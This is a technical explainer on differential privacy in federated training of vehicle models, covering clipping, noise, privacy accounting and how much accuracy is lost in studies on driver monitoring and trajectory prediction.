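# Differential privacy in federated training of driving models and what it costs in accuracy

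## How federated training, clipping and noise work

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or devices that produced it. Each participant, or client, computes a change to the model from its own data, and a server combines the changes. In a fleet of cars, the client is usually a vehicle, and the shared model might recognise a distracted driver, predict the path of the car ahead or find lane markings. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Engineers combine the two because leaving recordings in the car does not by itself keep their contents private, though the combination usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

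Cars are an obvious place to try federated training, because a car can send a model update that is far smaller than the recordings behind it. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that each vehicle generates 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data per day. European data-protection law also restricts what a company may do with the personal part of that data.

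### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from work on mobile phones by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Transferred to vehicles, one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the vehicles and sends them the current model parameters.
2. Each vehicle splits its own data into small batches and runs gradient descent over them, for one or more passes. It ends up with its own version of the parameters.
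3. The vehicle uploads that version or, equivalently, the difference u between the new parameters and the old ones. This difference is the update.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each vehicle by its share of the training examples, and adds the result to the old parameters. The next round begins from there.

Every round of federated training starts from a common copy of the model because averaging separately trained networks works better when they share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When the two networks started from the same parameters, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

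Vehicles drive on different roads, such as motorways or old town streets, so their local training moves the parameters in different directions. Such data are called "non-IID", meaning that the clients' examples do not come from one common distribution. The number of clients per round also varies widely between systems. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) gives hundreds to thousands for phones and similar devices, and five to ten where the clients are institutions such as hospitals. Both the differences in data and the number of clients affect how much accuracy is lost to differential privacy.

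### Why an update can reveal a driver, an image or a route

An update can reveal the data that produced it. McMahan and colleagues note in a footnote that if a model has a separate input for each word, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. A route model with separate parameters for each road segment would have the same weakness, because the parameters that changed would show which segments the car drove.

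Recovering an image from a gradient takes more work. An attacker can start from a random picture and a guessed label, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust the picture until that gradient matches the observed one. *Belt and Braces* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this attack and weaker ones that infer only whether a given record was in the training data or whether the data had some property. In vehicles, such attacks could expose personal data that the sensors collect. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) lists frequented locations, route choices, speed and braking habits, faces and fingerprints.

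The server is the best-placed attacker, since it sees each client's updates in every round and controls the parameters that clients receive. Long local training and dense networks make an attack harder but not impossible, and researchers have measured one on updates from vehicles. Cryptography can hide the individual updates so that the server receives only their sum. The finished model can still leak information to whoever uses it because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a model inevitably carries some knowledge of its training samples. Differential privacy addresses this remaining leak.

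### What ε and δ allow

Take a randomised training procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit of data, say everything from one driver. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy makes any given training result about as likely whether or not a particular driver takes part. ε limits how much that likelihood can change, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. Ignoring δ, one driver's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and about 2,981 times as likely when ε = 8.

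Suppose an attacker inspects the finished model to tell whether a certain driver contributed, and tolerates wrongly naming 1% of non-contributors. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits on the share of contributors the attacker can correctly name. With ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7%, compared with 1% for random guessing. With ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against this attack.

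ε can also be understood through randomised response, an older survey technique in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with some probability and otherwise give the opposite answer. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the probability of a truthful answer as e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 73%, so respondents can still plausibly deny that their answer was true. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which leaves almost no deniability.

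These figures are upper bounds, and they are often far too high for the kind of noise common in model training. If the exact formula for Gaussian noise replaces these general bounds, a mechanism that only just meets ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ lets the attacker described above identify about 25% of contributors. Terada and colleagues give the 2020 US census as an example. Its published ε is 19.61, but at a 1% false-positive rate its guarantee is as strong as a pure ε of about 4.25. A reported ε = 8 is therefore a much weaker guarantee than ε = 1, but it still offers some protection.

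The acceptable value of ε is still a matter of judgement. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) notes that deep learning work usually accepts ε up to 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) restates that paper's tiers: protection is strong for ε up to 1 and reasonable up to 10, and above that the guarantee is vacuous on its own. The *Critical Review* takes a stricter view, noting that the inventor of DP recommended values of at most 1. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that enough guidance now exists, and that complaints about choosing ε discourage people from using DP at all.

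### Clipping, then noise

To hide one client's contribution behind noise, an engineer has to know how large that contribution can be. Neural networks offer no such limit in advance, because an odd batch of data can produce an enormous gradient. Clipping imposes one. The client or the server measures the length (norm) ‖u‖ of the update and replaces u with

u · min(1, C/‖u‖).

With a bound of C = 1, clipping leaves an update of length 0.6 unchanged and shortens an update of length 5 to length 1 without changing its direction. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Adaptive clipping instead adjusts C during training.

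The client clips the difference rather than the parameters themselves because clipping the parameters can keep federated averaging from reaching the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* that, for any fixed bound, this happens on some simple problems. Differences are also shorter than the parameter vectors, so the bound C can be smaller.

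After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum of the updates by at most C. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise to each coordinate of that sum, with mean zero and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. For a single release with ε below 1, the textbook choice is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε close to 1, σ is about 4.8.

The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, and it achieves pure ε-DP (δ = 0), which Gaussian noise cannot do at any scale. However, the scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates, which can reach 1,000 for an update of length 1 with a million coordinates. Gaussian noise depends only on the length. This is the main reason training methods for neural networks usually use Gaussian noise, even though it requires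 a small nonzero δ.

### How privacy loss accumulates

A training run releases a new model every round, and each release reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε values of all the rounds, which gives a valid but loose bound on the total privacy loss. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) gives a tighter formula for repeated Laplace noise. For 1,000 steps at ε = 0.02 each, addition gives a total ε of 20, while the tighter formula gives about 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

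Gaussian noise makes the total privacy loss simpler to calculate. Each release has a privacy parameter μ, which is the largest change one vehicle can make divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For clipped updates, μ is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of the clipping limit. The total μ over several releases is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so T rounds give √T/σ. If every vehicle takes part in all of 100 rounds with σ = 1, μ reaches 10. At μ = 10, an attacker who wrongly names 1% of non-contributors could identify practically every contributor.

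Random selection reduces the privacy loss. When each step uses only a small random part of the data, most steps reveal nothing about a given person, and an observer cannot tell which steps those are. Abadi and colleagues developed an accounting method, the moments accountant, that uses this to give a tighter bound on the total loss. For the same training run of 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each and σ = 4, it gave ε = 1.26, while the best general theorem gave 9.34.

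The privacy benefit of sampling depends on selecting a small fraction of users in each round. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) tabulates ε for a million users and σ = 1. With 1,000 users per round, ε rose from 1.17 after one round to 1.39 after 10,000 rounds. With 10,000 users per round, it rose from 1.73 to 8.49 over the same number of rounds. Sampling gives no benefit in a trial where all ten vehicles train in every round.

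### What the guarantee protects, and from whom

The definition of DP does not specify what a "unit of data" is. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, takes one training example as the unit. At each step it draws a random group of examples, computes a gradient for each, clips each gradient to a maximum length C, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the group size and uses the result to update the parameters. On a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.3% without privacy to 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On small colour photographs it fell more, from about 80% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8.

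Protecting individual examples is often not enough to protect a driver. A cabin camera may record thousands of frames of the same face, and hiding the presence of any single frame does not hide the face. A per-example guarantee can be converted into one that covers all of a driver's frames, but under pure DP the ε for a group of k examples is k times larger. A driver with 1,000 frames, each protected at ε = 1, therefore has a formal bound of ε = 1,000.

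Under client-level DP, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in that one lacks everything a single client contributed. In DP-FedAvg, the version by McMahan and colleagues, the client trains as usual and clips its whole update once, and noise masks the clipped update. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how many frames went into the update. If two people share a car, or one person drives two, the guarantee applies to each client rather than each driver.

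Two experiments can therefore have the same ε and δ but offer quite different protection. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards institute NIST finalised in March 2025, treats guarantees with different units of privacy as not directly comparable.

Where the noise is added also depends on whom drivers need protection from. In central DP, vehicles send their clipped updates to a server, which adds noise once, to the total. This protects drivers from anyone who sees the resulting model, but the server still sees each vehicle's update. In local DP, each vehicle adds noise before it uploads, so drivers need not trust the server. The survey by Chellapandi and colleagues describes this approach in its account of a training round for vehicles. Each vehicle must add enough noise to hide its own update, so the average contains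 far more noise than in central DP. Distributed DP is a compromise in which vehicles add small amounts of noise and cryptography ensures that the server sees only the sum.

### Two different ways to lose accuracy

Clipping and noise harm training in different ways. Clipping introduces bias. Abadi and colleagues write that it "destroys the unbiasedness of the gradient estimate". Zhang and colleagues give an example with one parameter x and three clients, whose combined loss is lowest at x = 0. At that point the clients' gradients are −4, −2 and +6, which cancel. Clipping each to length 1 changes them to −1, −1 and +1, which sum to −1. Training then moves away from the correct answer and settles at x = ½, however many rounds are run, because the client with the largest gradient has lost most of its influence.

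The bias from clipping depends on how much the clients differ. If all updates have the same length, clipping only rescales the average, and a larger step size makes up for it. Zhang and colleagues tested clipping without noise, setting the clipping threshold C to half the average update length. On handwritten digits, AlexNet, an older image network, lost 0.19% accuracy when every client held a similar mix of digits and 3.60% when two digits dominated each client's data. ResNet-18, a network with shortcut connections between layers, lost 0.02% and 0.10% in the same two cases. Their comparison on photographs is weaker evidence because the "non-IID" clients, as described, had fewer images of every class.

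Clipping can even help. When the three clients in the miniature example each train to completion, federated averaging ends at x = 13/9 without clipping and closer to zero, at x = 2/3, with clipping. Long local training introduces its own bias, which clipping happens to counteract in this case by limiting the most extreme client.

Noise adds variance to training, but because its mean is zero, it does not push the model in any particular direction. The loss fluctuates from round to round, and late in training, when the useful updates have become small, the parameters keep moving around a good solution instead of converging to it. With a large step size, training may diverge. In Zhang and colleagues' convergence bound, the noise term grows with the number of parameters and the noise variance, and shrinks as more clients take part.

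Running the training with clipping alone and then with clipping and noise separates the two losses. Zhang and colleagues did so on photographs with 1,920 clients, 80 of them per round, at a client-level ε of 1.5:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without clipping (%) | Drop from clipping (%) | Further drop from noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 616,000 | 51.90 | 7.39 | 0.90 |
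| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 66.01 | 4.83 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 76.36 | 0.53 | 5.15 |

Noise did the most harm to the network that clipping harmed least. Size is probably part of the reason, but not all of it, since Abadi and colleagues widened the hidden layer of their digit-recognition network and saw no fall in accuracy.

Raising the clipping bound C reduces the error from clipping, because fewer updates are clipped, but it increases the noise in proportion, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Lowering σ to compensate would weaken the privacy guarantee.

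### A worked example with a million parameters

Suppose the model has d = 1,000,000 parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1, and n clients take part in a round with equal weight. Each clipped update has length at most 1, so their average does too. The average is usually shorter because the updates don't all point in the same direction.

With central DP, the server adds noise of standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum and then divides by n, so the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σC/n. The squares of the noise add up over d coordinates, so the whole noise vector has a length close to σC√d/n, or 1,000/n.

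With local DP, each client adds its own noise with standard deviation σC. Averaging the independent noise from n clients reduces it only by a factor of √n, so the noise vector in the average has length σC√d/√n, or 1,000/√n.

| Clients in the round | Noise length, central DP | Noise length, local DP | Longest possible averaged update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 316 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
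| 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Under central DP, the noise is 100 times as large as the largest possible signal with ten clients, and a tenth as large with 10,000. Local DP with 10,000 clients is as noisy as central DP with 100, and it would need 100 million clients to reduce the noise to a tenth of the largest possible signal.

The same σ gives different guarantees in the two noise columns. Under central DP with σ = 1, someone who sees the released average has μ = 1 for that round and can correctly identify about 9% of contributors at a 1% false-positive rate. The noise gives no protection against the server. Under local DP, the server sees each upload with noise already added. The usual local definition compares any two updates that a client might have sent, which can lie 2C apart, so μ is 2 and the corresponding detection rate is about 37%. An outsider who sees only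 the average of 10,000 such uploads learns much less than under central DP, because the average includes every client's noise. For that outsider, μ for the presence of one client is 0.01. Comparing central and local DP "at equal σ" therefore compares protection against different people. Random selection widens the gap further, because a server that receives the uploads knows who took part.

Training can still work when the noise vector is longer than the signal, because the noise is spread over a million unrelated directions while the useful part of an update points in one. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only σC/n. For 100 clients under central DP, the total noise length is 10, but the noise along the useful direction is about 0.01, against a signal of up to 1. The noise is also drawn afresh each round, so over T rounds it accumulates only in proportion to √T,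 while a consistent signal grows in proportion to T.

Random movement along the other 999,999 directions raises the loss wherever the loss surface curves. This damage grows with the square of the step size, while progress grows in proportion to it, so smaller steps reduce the damage relative to the progress. But smaller steps also require more rounds, and every round uses up privacy budget.

McMahan and colleagues trained a language model with 1.35 million parameters, a clipping bound of 20 and about 100 users per round. Noise of 0.024 per coordinate had almost no effect early in training, even though the full noise vector had length 28, longer than any possible averaged update. Later in training, noise above 0.012 slowed convergence slightly. With so few users per round, neither noise level gave a meaningful privacy guarantee. Reaching σ = 1 required noise of 0.2 per coordinate, a vector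 of length 232, which destroyed the model's accuracy.

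## Recognising distracted drivers

A driver-monitoring system uses a cabin camera to tell whether the driver is texting, drinking or reaching into the back seat. The images show faces and private behaviour, so engineers have a reason to combine federated training with DP. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) measured how much DP reduced accuracy on a task with ten classes: safe driving, texting with either hand, phoning with either hand, operating the radio, drinking, reaching behind, doing hair or make-up, and talking to a passenger.

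The training data combined two public collections, the State Farm Distracted Driver Detection dataset and the AUC Distracted Driver dataset, which together hold more than 50,000 labelled images. Each of six simulated clients held images of three to five drivers. The model was MobileNetV2-Tiny, an image network with about 2.2 million parameters, small enough for a car's computer. Training ran for 120 rounds with batches of 32 images, a clipping bound of C = 1.2 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1.2112. The results below are averages over three random seeds for each configuration.

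Assigning several drivers to each client is convenient but not typical. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (Li, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of partition a "simplified setup" and gives the example of activity data from 12 people divided among four artificial clients. A family car may well have three drivers. But a client with five drivers has more varied data than a car with one, so the clients differ less from each other and the federated task is probably easier.

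### The cost in accuracy and running time

Gül and colleagues also tested selective encryption, in which a client encrypts only the parameters of its update that changed by more than the noise level σC and sends the rest unencrypted. The server can add up the encrypted values without decrypting them. The table also includes two rules for resisting harmful updates. Trimmed mean discards extreme values of each parameter, and Krum keeps an update that lies close to the others.

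| Training method | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, poisoning (%) | Accuracy, interception (%) | Running time, no attack (plain averaging = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| DP-SGD | 80.0 | 74.0 | 10.4 | 23.4 |
| Selective encryption | 95.8 | 14.0 | 95.0 | 3.3 |
| DP-SGD and selective encryption | 82.2 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 25.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 0.9 |
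| Krum | 84.4 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 0.9 |

DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 80.0%, so the share of misclassified images more than tripled, from 6.2% to 20.0%. In the runs with selective encryption, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 82.2%. Both drops are about 14 percentage points. Gül and colleagues give a range of 11.6 to 13.8 points, but the lower figure compares an encrypted private run with an unencrypted baseline, so it also includes the effect of encryption.

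Encryption does not alter the training, so it is unlikely to explain why the encrypted runs scored about two points higher. Gül and colleagues report a standard deviation of less than 1.5 points between seeds, and with three runs each, a gap of two points can arise by chance. The Krum results suggest that some of the variation is larger, since Krum reached 84.4% without an attack and 92.8% with one, and there is no obvious reason for an attack to improve accuracy by eight points. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, but a 14-point loss that appears in both comparisons is harder to attribute to chance.

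DP-SGD also made training about 23 times slower. Plain training took 379 seconds and DP-SGD took 8,848, or about six minutes against two and a half hours, with all six clients simulated on one machine. DP-SGD is slower because it has to compute and clip the gradient of each example before adding them up, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the software and the model, so a factor of 23 is not inherent to DP. *FedMamba-IoMT*, which trains a detector of intrusions into networks of medical devices, reports that DP-SGD added between 16% and 32% to the training time. Gül and colleagues leave measurements on in-vehicle hardware to future work.

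### From ε = 4 in one round to 48.94 in total

The abstract of *SecureDrive-FL* gives the privacy level as ε = 4 per round. The noise multiplier follows from the textbook formula for a single Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε = √(2 ln 125,000)/4 = 4.845/4 = 1.2112.

The theorem behind this formula covers only ε below 1, so it does not justify the value at ε = 4. The exact condition for Gaussian noise does. If one image can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, the smallest valid δ for a given ε is

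δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 1.2112 and ε = 4 this gives a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, well below the 10⁻⁵ that Gül and colleagues allow. With δ fixed at 10⁻⁵, the same noise achieves an ε of about 3.5. The noise is therefore slightly stronger than a single release at ε = 4 requires.

This check depends on how the clients clip gradients. The paper's text describes clipping the gradient of each image, but the printed algorithm divides the images into "microbatches" and clips the gradient of each microbatch as a whole. If a microbatch holds several images, replacing one of them can reverse a clipped gradient of length C, a change of up to 2C. The ε of one round would then be about 7.9.

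The larger problem is that the privacy loss accumulates over 120 rounds. Adding up the ε of each round gives a total of 480. The tighter rule for Gaussian noise gives μ = √120/1.2112, or about 9, which corresponds to a total ε of about 79 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Gül and colleagues report a total of 48.94, which they calculated with Rényi accounting, a successor of the moments accountant.

A total below 79 is possible only if each step uses a random sample of a client's images. The paper's privacy theorem assumes such sampling, but in the printed algorithm every client goes through all its training images and adds noise once per round, which would give no benefit from sampling. The paper also omits how many images each client holds and how many steps it takes per round, and a reader would need both to recompute the total. The reported 48.94 may be right for the software that Gül and colleagues ran, but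 it doesn't follow from the published description.

Both totals are far above 10, which Ponomareva and colleagues describe as the usual ceiling in deep learning. After one round with this noise and no sampling, an attacker who sees every noisy gradient can identify at most about 7% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate. For Gaussian noise with a total ε of 48.94, that limit is above 99.9%, so the formal guarantee offers little protection, although an attacker with less access would identify fewer images.

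### One image or one driver

Even a small ε would protect only one image at a time. The six clients have three to five drivers each, or 18 to 30 in total. If all 50,000 images are divided among them, the average driver appears in more than 1,600. An ε that is already weak for one image becomes meaningless as a limit when converted to cover all of a driver's images.

Six clients are too few to protect whole clients instead of single images at this noise level. If each client clipped its complete update and added noise with the same σ, the noise in the average would be about 730 times as long as the longest possible average update. With per-image protection and batches of 32, the ratio for a single step is about 23, because noise is added once for all 32 images. The 14-point loss therefore results from protecting only single images, and protecting drivers in the same experiment would cause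 a much larger loss.

In a second paper from the same institute in Stuttgart, *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026) attempt the harder guarantee, where the unit of privacy is everything one client contributes. They train a model to recognise states such as relaxed, concentrated and drowsy from headband recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The data did not come specifically from driving, but drowsiness is one of the main things a driver monitor has to detect. All five clients take part in every round.

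The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the clients add noise to only a few of them. They clip and add noise to their updates for the network's last layer, which has 325 parameters and turns features of the signal into a classification. They send the updates for the other 23,584 parameters without noise. At the same number of rounds, this change alone made ε 200 times smaller, and training for fewer rounds brought the total down to about 10.4. Accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of training without privacy.

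The ε of 10.4 for a whole person covers only 1.4% of the model, so it is a weaker guarantee than it looks beside the 48.94 for one image. A client's data also shape the other parameters, which have no DP guarantee, so the complete model has no finite ε. The paper acknowledges this and recommends either a stronger defence for the unprotected part or noise on the whole model, which would reduce accuracy. The accuracy comparison is also a weak test. The main classification result is 50.5%, about twice the rate of random guessing, and a model that starts so low has little accuracy to lose. The result also comes from only six seeds, which could easily miss a moderate loss.

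### Two malicious clients out of six

Gül and colleagues also tested whether DP-SGD protects the shared model from poisoning. Two of the six clients sent updates crafted to plant a backdoor that would make the model classify the driver as phoning with the right hand whenever an image contained a certain visual trigger.

Under plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy to 10.4%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes, and the trigger never produced the intended answer. With DP-SGD, accuracy was 74.0%, six points lower than without an attack, and the trigger worked on 3.9% of the test images.

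Robust aggregation did even better. Trimmed mean reached 91.4% accuracy, with the trigger working on 0% of images, and Krum reached 90.2%, with the trigger working on 1.9%. Both took about as long as plain averaging. Neither protects privacy, but on these figures an engineer concerned only with poisoning would have no reason to choose DP-SGD, which lowers accuracy by 14 points without an attack and is about 17 points less accurate than trimmed mean during one. None of the reported runs combines DP-SGD with either rule.

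Gül and colleagues attribute the protection to DP-SGD's limit on the size of updates. That is plausible, because an attacker who can send an enormous update can dominate an average of six updates. But they report no run with clipping alone or noise alone, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The paper mentions plain averaging with norm clipping as an additional measure, but no reported result isolates its effect.

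In the paper's version of DP-SGD, each client clips gradients on its own device and the server adds up whatever it receives, so a malicious client could skip the clipping. The description of the attack doesn't make clear whether the two simulated attackers clipped their gradients. If they did, DP-SGD gets credit in the experiment for a limit that real attackers would ignore. A more informative test would have the server clip all incoming updates, first without noise and then with it.

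In a separate interception test, an attacker on the network replaced updates on their way to the server. Accuracy fell to 10.4% with DP-SGD alone, as expected, since adding noise to an update does not stop an attacker from replacing it. With selective encryption added, accuracy was 78.2%. Encryption may not explain the whole difference, because trimmed mean reached 95.2% without it, and SecureDrive-FL's design also has the server discard rounds in which the model's error suddenly changes.

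### Other measurements in vehicles

Few driver-monitoring studies train the same model with and without DP. Novikova, Fomichov and colleagues (2022) did so for a related task in *Analysis of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*. They used speed, acceleration and rotation data from two dumpers (construction trucks that carry soil and rock) to recognise whether a vehicle was moving, idle, loading or discharging. They trained the model with PFL, a federated learning framework from Baidu in which each client adds its own noise.

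With ε = 0.1 per training step and δ = 10⁻⁵, accuracy was about 10% lower than with plain averaging, and with batches of 100 it fell by almost half. Accuracy with DP-SGD was 64% with two clients and about 75% with four. Every client held a quarter of the data, so four clients had twice as much data as two. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the additional data, as Novikova and colleagues suggest, rather than from the larger fleet.

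Novikova and colleagues also raised ε per step from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes the noise ten times smaller, but accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that noise did not cause most of the loss. Other possible causes are clipping and a fault in the software, since they call the implementation "rather raw". Training with DP-SGD also took much longer than plain averaging, and network traffic rose from megabytes to gigabytes, which adding noise alone cannot explain.

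An ε of 0.1 per step is not comparable with the ε of 4 per round in *SecureDrive-FL*, although it appears much stricter. In the study by Novikova and colleagues, each client had about 420,000 samples, so a single pass over the data in batches of 100 takes 4,200 steps. The total ε depends on the number of steps and how the software samples the data. Both studies protect single records, in one case a photograph and in the other a sensor reading, which reveals even less about a person. The similar size of their accuracy losses doesn't mean that they measured the same quantity.

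Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards driver distraction detection*, likewise combine clipping with Gaussian noise, using a detector that draws boxes around objects such as a phone. They report higher accuracy than a centrally trained model. This does not show that the noise has no effect on accuracy, because they also improved the detector, which could have offset any loss.

### Drivers who were not in the training data

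The accuracy of a driver monitor depends on whether the people in the test images also appear in the training data. In *Federated Learning for Drowsiness Detection in Connected Vehicles*, Lindskog, Spannagl and Prehofer (2024) reached 99.2% accuracy without DP in distinguishing yawning, talking and normal driving. They split nearly 128,000 video frames at random, so almost identical frames of the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

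Models can score much lower on people they were not trained on. *Lightweight 2D-1D CNN for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection with Federated Learning* reports 95.27% for a federated model on the dataset it was trained on, but 77.86% on unseen subjects. A centrally trained model fell only from 99% to 98.06%. In Gül, Singh and Naik's *MultiMental-IAS* (2026), a dataset of 23 people in a driving simulator, the best macro-F1 score was 0.94 for familiar drivers and 0.485 for unseen drivers. Macro-F1 averages a measure of precision and recall over the classes, and a perfect model scores 1. The two best models used different combinations of sensors, so the change of drivers does not explain the whole gap.

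In *SecureDrive-FL*, each client splits its own images into training and evaluation sets, and the paper does not report keeping any drivers out of training. The 93.8% may therefore partly reflect what the model learned about particular faces, clothes and car interiors. A driver-level privacy guarantee would have to suppress this knowledge, because it depends on one person's data. Accuracy would then fall further on familiar drivers than on new ones, and a manufacturer selling the model to new customers would care mainly about accuracy on new drivers. Testing private and non-private versions on drivers held out of training would measure that loss.

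## Predicting vehicle trajectories

Trajectory prediction uses sensors that face the road instead of the driver. A model takes the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians over the last few seconds, often together with a map, and estimates where they will be over the next few. The car then plans its own path around them. Position data can identify people even without showing their faces. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that four locations can identify 95% of users in phone connection data, and that taxi drivers' break times can reveal whether they are practising Muslims.

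Many of the people in these recordings are not clients, because a vehicle trains on the movements of the cars around it, whose drivers may never have joined the fleet. Client-level DP hides one vehicle's recording of a nearby driver, but if ten participating vehicles recorded the same person, that person's ε is ten times larger under pure DP.

### Displacement error

The usual measures of accuracy are distances in metres between predicted and true positions. Travagliati and Merani (2026), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction through LoRA Federated Training*, give the standard definitions. For J trajectories with T future time steps each, where x is the true position and x̂ the predicted one, the average displacement error (ADE) is

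ADE = (1/(J·T)) · Σⱼ Σₜ ‖x̂ₜʲ − xₜʲ‖,

and the final displacement error (FDE) counts only the last step:

FDE = (1/J) · Σⱼ ‖x̂_Tʲ − x_Tʲ‖.

If a prediction misses by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.7 metres and its FDE is 1.3 metres. Errors usually grow with time, so FDE is normally larger.

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so many models output several possible paths. Researchers then often report the minimum ADE (minADE), which is the average error along the predicted path whose endpoint is closest to the true one. The minimum FDE (minFDE) is the endpoint error of the same path. Both measures score only this best path, so a minADE of 0.7 metres is a weaker result than an ADE of 0.7 metres. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which every predicted endpoint is more than a set distance, commonly 2 metres, from the true one.

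### The cost of federation without noise

Federated training can reduce accuracy even without added noise. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving and Uncertainty-Aware Federated Trajectory Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, measured this loss on Argoverse, a public dataset of driving scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami. Their model, a small transformer network called HiVT, uses two seconds of movement to predict the next three. They divided about 206,000 training scenes among 100 simulated vehicles, 50 in each city. In each round, the server picked ten vehicles, and each made four training passes over its own data.

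| Training | Rounds | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | – | 0.685 | 1.028 | 10.4 |
| Federated | 50 | 0.818 | 1.318 | 14.0 |
| Federated | 150 | 0.751 | 1.170 | 12.3 |
| Federated | 250 | 0.730 | 1.122 | 11.4 |
| One vehicle alone | 50 | 0.992 | 1.732 | 20.7 |
| One vehicle alone | 250 | 1.059 | 1.896 | 24.5 |

After 150 rounds, the error with federated training was 6.6 centimetres (about 10%) higher than with central training. After 250 rounds, the gap was 4.5 centimetres (about 7%). The error was still falling at that point, so part of the gap at round 150 came from stopping early. But by round 250 the average vehicle had made about 100 passes over its data, so further rounds may help little.

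The vehicle that trained alone had a minADE of 0.992 metres after 50 rounds and then got worse as it overfitted. The shared model's error was about 26 centimetres lower, a gap nearly six times the error that federation itself added. This gap roughly indicates how much DP could reduce accuracy before federation stopped being worthwhile.

The group's later paper, *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026), confirms the figures. Averaged over two random seeds, the same experiment gave a minADE of 0.754 metres after 150 rounds and 0.731 after 250. The group also trained a newer network, HPNet, with 30% of the vehicles in each round. With random selection, the minADE was 0.754 metres when the difficulty of the scenes varied greatly between vehicles and 0.701 when the scenes were spread more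 evenly. Choosing vehicles with complex scenes or a high training loss reduced these errors to 0.669 and 0.698.

The HPNet results do not change the estimate of how much accuracy federated training loses, because Xie and colleagues report no centrally trained HPNet. The minADE and minFDE of one of their comparison methods also do not change across the three data splits they tried. Separate training runs would rarely agree to three decimal places, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

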